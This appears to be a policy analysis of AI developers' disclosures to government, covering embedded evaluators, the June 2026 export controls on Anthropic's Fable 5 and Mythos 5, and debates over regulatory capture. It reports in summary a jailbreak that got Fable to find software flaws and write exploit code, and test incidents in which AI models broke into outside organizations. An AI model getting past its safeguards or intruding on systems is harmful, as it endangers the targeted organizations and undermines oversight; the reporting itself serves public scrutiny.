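In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. OpenAI said it would do the same. An embedded evaluator could learn which tests a developer had run before the developer chose which results to publish. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in June might have seen the alert after which on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. The METR and Redwood researchers reached their agreement with OpenAI on July 29, more than two weeks after the attack ended.

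An evaluator paid by a developer has a reason to please it, but an unpaid evaluator can have a similar reason. METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it used free computing credits for the analysis. It still needed OpenAI's consent to enter, to return and to see more data. The researchers thanked OpenAI's staff and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They may well be right, since the company gave them far more than it had to. But an organization that hopes to be invited again would have reason to be polite anyway, so readers should give more weight to its findings than to its praise.

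Outside evaluators can also need checking. Irregular ran the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into three organizations, and Casar's group asked why Irregular hadn't detected the breaches. A firm in that position would have to report its own mistake to a client that could replace it.

A clean report is stronger evidence of safety when the evaluator is better at finding problems. Suppose an aide thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Larkfield's model has a serious problem, and that evaluators never raise false alarms. If the evaluator catches 80 percent of serious problems, a clean report should lower her estimate to 5 percent. If it catches only 40 percent, her estimate should fall only to 13 percent. Larkfield would therefore benefit from hiring the second evaluator if she assumed it was as good as the first. She can guard against this by asking what problems the evaluator has found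 at other companies, and whether any of them stopped inviting it afterward.

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the Hugging Face investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies would not agree to it. The board can investigate without an airline's permission, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the nearest federal equivalent for AI, has no comparable power over AI companies.

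## When government acts on a disclosure in ways the developer did not request

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release, forcing the company to switch off its two best models in a single evening. Anthropic had warned for two months about what such models could do, and on June 10 it had asked Congress for a legal power to block dangerous ones, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead sent the company a private letter that gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

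### From the launch to the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public on June 9 with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. At the launch, Anthropic warned that someone would probably eventually find a broad jailbreak, or method of getting around such safeguards. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

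Officials already had doubts about Anthropic. They had approved its list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. But the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

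On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that his researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable. They had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon had already notified Anthropic. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

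Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened on June 12. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Administration officials told Cai and Haslett (*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, 2026) that they had urged the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Dario Amodei argued in three calls that the jailbreak was narrow. David Sacks, who advises the administration on AI, wrote that Amodei refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

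Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether in China, Canada or Anthropic's own offices. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

### How a letter can do the work of a rule

Lutnick used an "is informed" notice, a letter in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a license for particular exports. Agencies usually publish a proposed rule and take comments before binding a whole industry. An "is informed" notice skips those steps because it applies a power already in the export regulations, and it takes effect at once, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It doesn't publish them,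 and they often precede broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The letter applied to users inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), that covers exports with an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. Both uses were new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not count remote use of cloud software as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced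 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and never receive the models themselves. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

The breadth of the order is even harder to reconcile with the regulation, which concerns hostile military intelligence. The order imposed a worldwide license requirement, and a British member of parliament said hospitals in his country had been using Fable. Charlie Bullock called the letter's legal basis "very shaky". Rozenshtein considers it at least plausible, because export law also controls information needed to develop or use certain cyberattack tools, and a model's answers might contain it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

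### Twelve questions from the House

On June 18, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, the US House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked 12 questions and requested answers by June 26. Two days before the letter, Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, had told reporters that nobody had briefed him on the reasoning behind the order, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*.

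On June 26 the department partly reversed itself, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, took questions at a House Foreign Affairs budget hearing (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony and the press accounts only partly answer the June 18 letter.

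| What the four members asked | What became public |
|---|---|
| Which legal authority did the department use? | Bloomberg published the letter, which names the two grounds |
| Did it follow the interagency and public notice process in the emerging-technology law? | Kessler said there was no interagency review and that the law required none |
| What showed a risk of military intelligence use? | Kessler cited an evaluation of the risks but gave no findings |
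| Who did the technical evaluation? | Kessler pointed to CAISI; a White House official had named the National Security Agency |
| Do other available models have the same capability? | Anthropic said yes for everything in Amazon's report; an administration official said no other model had passed the level of Mythos |
| Did the company get the facts and a chance to fix the problem? | The two sides contradict each other |
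| What would end the restrictions? | Anthropic added a safeguard and CAISI tested it, but the department's criteria remain unclear |
| Should other developers expect the same? | Kessler said the government has "tools at our disposal" |

Kessler's answer on process is probably right for the military intelligence ground but less convincing for the emerging-technology ground, because the members cited a specific provision that they read as requiring public notice. In August, the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) still described the government's concern as "undisclosed" and the settlement as reached "outside of public view".

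### Whose information led to the order

Officials knew about the danger from Anthropic's disclosures, Amazon's report and whatever the government had found itself. Amazon's report is the only one of these that people on both sides identify as the trigger. Sacks wrote publicly that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak and that this led to the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also dates the order to the moment officials learned of the report.

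Kessler told the hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation, and he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Both accounts could be true, since the call could have prompted the evaluation. But the department had only about a day between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. CAISI might have relied on earlier tests, because the government had helped to probe Fable's safeguards before the launch. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and improved safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, whatever persuaded Lutnick probably came from elsewhere, and the National Security Agency is the most likely source. A White House official said that the agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

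Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a report that damaged Anthropic would also damage Amazon, and Jassy probably believed what he told Bessent. But Amazon also builds competing models and sells cloud services to the government, which gives it some reason to look vigilant. It is unclear how the subject came up. Two people familiar with Amazon said Jassy raised it during a call about something else, while another said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If officials asked, the report came partly from the government's own checking.

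Even if we believe Jassy, we still don't know how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. So the jailbreak had not unlocked any ability unique to Mythos. This claim suits Anthropic, but anyone with Amazon's report could easily check it by running the same comparison on models already on the market. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government had overreacted.

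The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, and the same method might have produced something worse if they had kept going. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that the jailbreak opened up the model's full hacking abilities, but they offered no evidence. Anthropic's new safeguard blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

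No official account cites Anthropic's own warnings as the trigger, but they probably affected how officials read Amazon's report. A trick that gets an ordinary model to find bugs is a minor nuisance, but it is alarming when the model's maker has called the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public.

### Did Anthropic bring this on itself?

A Trump administration official told Politico that a company can't say its product might destroy the world and "then not expect the government to be involved". Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, quotes the remark in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026) and argues that Anthropic had begged for intervention to serve its own interests. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times finding that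 5 in every 1,000 words Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026 were about risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman.

On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Decker calls this an export control, but Mayer Brown and Axios describe a request, which OpenAI accepted while saying it would have preferred a normal release. CAISI tested the model, OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and by July 8 Commerce had cleared the model for broad release. The government intervened even though OpenAI had warned less about risks, which suggests that its main concern was hacking ability rather than the warnings. It treated OpenAI more gently, though OpenAI had also just seen how it treated a company that argued.

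On the other reading, the problem was the lack of a fair legal process. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that Trump's June 2 executive order set up only voluntary testing and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Anthropic needed a license. Officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" the order, although Anthropic says it had notified them and let them test the safeguards. Bennie Thompson, the top Democrat on House Homeland Security, said companies were "left guessing on how to comply". In a letter reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for an open and scientific process.

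The government has a reasonable defense. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials believed, weeks of public comment would have given attackers time to use it, and publishing the evidence would have shown them how. Helen Toner called export controls "very poorly suited" to the purpose in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), because they cut off allied governments that needed the models for cyber defense. But Congress had not provided a better tool, and officials could agree with her and still say that nothing else available to them would have worked by Friday evening.

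Urgency can justify a fast order, but it doesn't explain why the company learned so little about the threat, or why the four House members were still asking for the factual basis six days later. A law could allow an immediate suspension and still require officials to give the company their evidence in confidence and defend the order soon afterward. The official who spoke to Politico is right that a company that warns of catastrophe should expect attention, which explains the government's interest in Fable. But most of what was wrong with the order came from the lack of process. Anthropic drew a similar lesson, and its October draft bill would bar agencies from suspending a model without a judge's approval.

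*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a commentary on the order, suggested that Anthropic might privately see the order as a partial win, because it set a precedent for requiring a license. It predicted that the company would propose licensing before release. The October draft contains no licenses, which counts against that prediction.

### Whether developers now disclose less

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic's experience gives developers some grounds for caution. It told officials about the release beforehand and still lost the model. It also told them about the 50 extra organizations, and that disclosure damaged their trust in the company.

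A developer that stays silent also risks a suspension, because someone else may report the problem. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, finds a minor jailbreak in its model. If it tells the government, there is a 5 percent chance that officials suspend the model. If it says nothing, there is a 20 percent chance that a customer finds and reports the jailbreak, and officials suspend the model after half of such reports. The risk from silence is then 10 percent, so Larkfield should disclose the jailbreak. If the chance of a customer finding and reporting it were only 4 percent, the risk from silence would be 2 percent, and Larkfield would do better to keep quiet. All these numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the order encourages developers to disclose problems that outsiders can find in a released model and discourages them from disclosing problems that only they can see,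 such as incidents during internal tests. Legislators depend on developers most for information about those internal problems.

Kessler's answer to Representative Ami Bera made it even riskier for developers to stay silent. Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, and Kessler said companies now knew the government could limit their models if they didn't follow the executive order's path.

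Developers have so far shown no public sign of disclosing less. On June 30, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and its threat reports before publication. It also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and began drafting a common severity scale so that developers and governments could discuss them "in consistent terms". These promises are weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to disclose, because it made them on the day the government lifted the controls and may have had little choice.

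Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations is better evidence. It concerned internal tests, where a developer could most easily have hidden a problem, and it came only a month after the controls ended. But OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had just put every developer's tests under suspicion, so Anthropic may have expected the breaches to come out anyway. Repeating the Financial Times' word count for the second half of 2026 would show whether Anthropic has toned down its public warnings, but not whether it has held back findings.

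## The dispute over motive

In October 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Several researchers argue nearly the opposite, that developers use talk of safety to win rules too weak to hurt them. The companies respond that they believe their warnings and have suffered for giving them. Legislators can't observe motives, but each account predicts different lobbying, some of which leaves evidence.

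### The charge of fear-mongering

Sacks was replying on X to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay Anthropic's Jack Clark adapted from a conference talk. Clark compared his audience to children who see shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the light comes on, the shapes are real creatures. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid". Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

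Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many policies. A week later, Dario Amodei answered more fully, writing that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that California's S.B. 53, which the company had supported, exempted businesses with revenue below $500 million. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, since smaller companies that train frontier models still have some duties under the law, though very few startups do.

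The claim about startups is the weakest part of Sacks's charge. In Wei, Ezell and colleagues' 2024 study *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, an economist at a US think tank said the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that protect them from competitors. It also predicts that industries threatened by AI, such as education, health care and law, would put pressure on such a regulator.

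Regulatory capture could still work against mid-sized rivals. If a yearly evaluation cost every covered developer $15 million, that would be 3 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.03 percent for one earning $50 billion. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may also want its existing practices written into law, because this costs it little and forces competitors up to the same level. A company with this motive would make the same request whether or not it believed in the risk.

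Critics of new technology laws make a broader version of this argument. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that a regulated industry has much more at stake than any single voter, so the largest companies tend to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rely on general law, such as liability for harm, instead of new AI statutes. But Anthropic's June framework preserves state liability claims, and a company seeking only to protect itself would more likely have asked Congress to limit them.

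Accusers can have interests too. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, including those from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, because the accusations seem to serve the accuser. Sacks is a venture capitalist and wanted Congress to override the kind of state laws that Anthropic supported. He may still be right, but legislators should discount his accusation for the same reason they discount a developer's warning.

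A later criticism of Anthropic is "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as a company hyping its products as so good that they're bad. This criticism doesn't depend on Anthropic wanting any law. Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, confidentially filed to go public. Days later, it suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement.

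If Anthropic's warnings were marketing, they should mostly be about how powerful its models are. The announcement that Mythos had found thousands of software flaws fits that prediction well, but the July admission that Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations fits poorly, because it made the company look careless to the corporate customers it depends on. Jon Decker, in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei to the boy who cried wolf. That comparison only works if the earlier warnings were false, and Decker doesn't identify one that was.

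### The charge of seeking weak rules

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and other civil society groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a company can capture policy by weakening rules or by strengthening them. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

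Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Several experts worried that voluntary plans such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to a model's abilities, would become the starting point for law. Another complaint was that companies draw officials into technical arguments on subjects the companies know far better.

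Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy. The study records informed opinion from a time when there were hardly any federal AI rules to capture, and it cannot show how often companies changed a law. It still counts against the assumption that capture always means stricter rules.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) explain how safety testing itself could weaken regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technologies that help companies avoid existing law and efforts to change the law. They analyzed companies' public statements and found two claims that support each other. Companies describe their tests as rigorous, which makes voluntary commitments based on those tests look adequate, and describe the science of testing as young, which makes binding law look premature.

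OpenAI called the science of AI risk evaluation "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. Amodei made the same point in a 2024 letter on S.B. 1047, a California safety bill, and called it "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge also quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that its scaling policy would not change current uses of Claude. They argue that presenting tests this way can keep government attention on research and voluntary promises for years.

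The developers' best reply is that both claims can be true, because a test can reliably measure whether a model exploits a browser even though nobody has a good test for whether developers could lose control of it. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests fail to protect anyone, and they can't establish why companies wrote the documents just by reading them. Their account also fits 2026 less well than 2024, because both companies now ask for mandatory evaluation, and Anthropic wrote in June that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient".

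Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to count how often news reports describe regulatory capture. They looked for 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and private meetings to bribery and hype, in 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a collection of articles on regulation and capture that experts had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI law.

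The researchers recorded 249 instances and found at least one in all but 11 articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that the experts collected but only 3 percent of the Reuters sample, so the choice of articles strongly affected the count. Two people labeled each article. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences until they agreed, which can correct mistakes but doesn't show that another pair would reach the same labels. Birhane and colleagues say their results don't measure the extent of capture or its effect on rules.

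Their list also shows how hard it is to infer motive from what a company says. It includes promoting AI's capabilities without evidence, playing down its risks, and posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, so a critic could find a mechanism that fits a company whether it stresses danger or minimizes it. Birhane and colleagues also found 11 types of argument used for capture, which are more informative. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the country will fall behind. None was a warning that the company's own models are dangerous, although the sample ended before the disclosures of 2026.

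Sacks's charge and Yew and Judge's argument imply opposite lobbying. If Sacks is right, a developer should ask for strict, expensive rules and defend the states that pass them. Anthropic's June 2026 request for a power to block models fits that account. If Yew and Judge are right, a developer should favor voluntary commitments and ask legislators to wait, which fits Anthropic's 2024 letter. Critics who switch charges whenever the company changes its position can't be proved wrong, so legislators learn nothing from them. The former staffer's version is the most serious because a rule that is strict for rivals but cheap for the company requesting it would fit both charges.

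### The developers' case that they are sincere

Anthropic can cite its losses as evidence of its sincerity. The White House attacked it publicly, and the Commerce Department shut down its best models in June. The company also stopped selling to businesses that Chinese companies control, which Amodei has said cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Giving up those customers makes its request for chip controls somewhat more believable. The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk is weaker evidence, because it followed a dispute over military uses of Claude rather than a warning about danger.

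Anthropic's success makes these losses hard to measure. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that people had told him to stop supporting regulation and export controls because the government might retaliate. He replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year the company had been speaking out. He meant this as a reason not to be afraid, but it also weakens the claim that speaking out hurts the company. Quartz wrote that the essay "also reads as a positioning statement".

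Nobody knows what the valuation would have been without the advocacy. If a company worth $60 billion grew sixfold while speaking out but would have grown sevenfold otherwise, its advocacy cost it $60 billion, though the public would see only the $300 billion gain. The same sixfold rise could also have happened if the warnings led cautious customers to buy more, in which case the advocacy made money.

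Amodei went further in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks for a slowdown that would bind his own company. He proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. A company that cared only about selling its next model would have little reason to ask for a delay.

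But a slowdown affects leaders and followers differently. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is six months ahead of its rival Corvane. If both work at half speed, Corvane needs 12 months to reach where Larkfield is today, so Larkfield's lead doubles to 12 months. If only Larkfield slows to half speed, Corvane catches up in a year. A slowdown for everyone could therefore help the leader, while slowing down alone would be a clear sacrifice.

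Embedded evaluators are the only measure Anthropic promised without waiting for others. Coordination and international agreement are conditional on other companies and governments acting too. This condition is reasonable because if one careful company slows down alone, a less careful one may take its place. It also means that Anthropic has had to give up little so far for its call for a slowdown. Legislators would learn more about Anthropic's sincerity from what it did if some rivals refused.

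### Bootleggers, Baptists and DuPont

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how people with good motives and people with selfish ones can support the same law. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close on Sundays.

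The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns. But it argues that developers have a motive for regulatory capture because competition is fierce and strict rules could protect the leaders from it. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

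The theory does not establish whether the danger is real. R Street applies it "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks" and recommends private governance through insurers and standards bodies. That recommendation rests on its own assumption that private rules would be enough. The theory also fits AI imperfectly. Yandle's legislators could listen to the Baptists without hearing from a bootlegger, but a frontier developer can supply the evidence of danger and the moral argument while also standing to profit from the law.

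DuPont's part in the ban on CFCs shows why a company's selfish motive for supporting a law doesn't settle whether the law is good. CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and foams, destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. DuPont was the largest producer and had resisted limits for years. In 1986, after scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, the company began to support international limits. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs.

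On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions in CFCs. On March 15, a scientific panel organized by NASA reported that ozone was declining over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont had commercial reasons to accept a ban. CFCs were cheap and brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and a ban would create demand for the more expensive substitutes it was developing. But those reasons were much the same on March 4 as on March 24, so they don't explain the timing as well as the panel's report does. The report may also have raised DuPont's fear of lawsuits and of a tighter treaty. DuPont's motives were probably mixed, but the ban was still right, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

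Motive matters more for AI than it did for CFCs because so much of the evidence belongs to the companies. Legislators didn't need to trust DuPont, because satellites and ground stations that it did not control had measured the loss of ozone. Someone who doubted the company's motives could read the panel's report. For AI, the closest equivalent to that independent evidence is the British tests of Mythos, but they needed Anthropic's permission.

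### Four tests of a developer's request

The evidence so far suggests four questions that an outsider can ask without reading anyone's mind. They apply equally to OpenAI and Anthropic.

If a policy request would cost the company more than its rivals, regulatory capture is an unlikely explanation. If it wouldn't, that is weaker evidence about motive, because even a sincere company would spend little to comply with strict rules if it already takes precautions. Anthropic's June request includes fines tied to global revenue, which would fall hardest on the largest developers, including Anthropic. But Anthropic already does much of the testing and publishing that the law would require, and stricter chip controls would mainly hurt Nvidia and Chinese developers.

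OpenAI's blueprint mostly repeats duties the company already has under state law, and OpenAI can afford the yearly audit more easily than a smaller competitor can. Its request for faster permits would lower its own costs. Taken as a whole, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's requests clearly pass this test. Their positions on liability meet it best, and Anthropic's is firmer.

One way to assess a developer's motive is to see whether it keeps requesting a policy once that policy would burden it more. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models and revoke licenses when necessary. Two years later, he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would not give the government power to stop a release. Models became much more capable between 2023 and 2026,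 so if OpenAI supported licensing because of the danger, it had more reason to support it in 2026.

Anthropic's position moved toward stricter rules between its 2024 letter and its June 2026 framework, then partly back in its October draft bill. After the June shutdown, even a sincere company might have wanted a judge involved, but that doesn't explain why the draft left so little room for later rulemaking.

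Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Critics can cite a 2023 TIME report that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI law while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. Birhane and colleagues note that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped form a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money on elections, to promote "industry-friendly policies". Brockman's views may differ from OpenAI's, but legislators can reasonably ask the company which policies it wants.

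Anthropic's leaked draft was weaker than its published framework in several places. But its private campaign in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws matched what Amodei argued in the New York Times, and that position annoyed the White House. Comparing companies' private and public positions probably makes them look less consistent than they are, because journalists seek out and publish private documents that contradict a company's public position, while a private memo that repeats it is unlikely to be reported. Lobbying filings are too vague to correct this bias.

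**Does the company disclose unwelcome findings as readily as useful ones?** Reassuring results and evidence of its own mistakes are both unwelcome to a company that wants strict rules. Anthropic's record is mixed. It published the hacking tests that Mythos failed. But its June policy paper left out the reassuring result on automated research, and when it disclosed its models' three break-ins, it didn't make clear when it had learned of them.

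OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had already made public, much faster than it told Australia about the Medicare breach, but two such different incidents can't establish a habit. To apply the test properly, a committee would ask both companies when they discovered and disclosed each serious finding over a year. If Larkfield took about 10 days to announce results that supported its bill and 60 days to announce equally complex results that embarrassed the company, legislators would have good evidence of selective disclosure without knowing what its executives believed.
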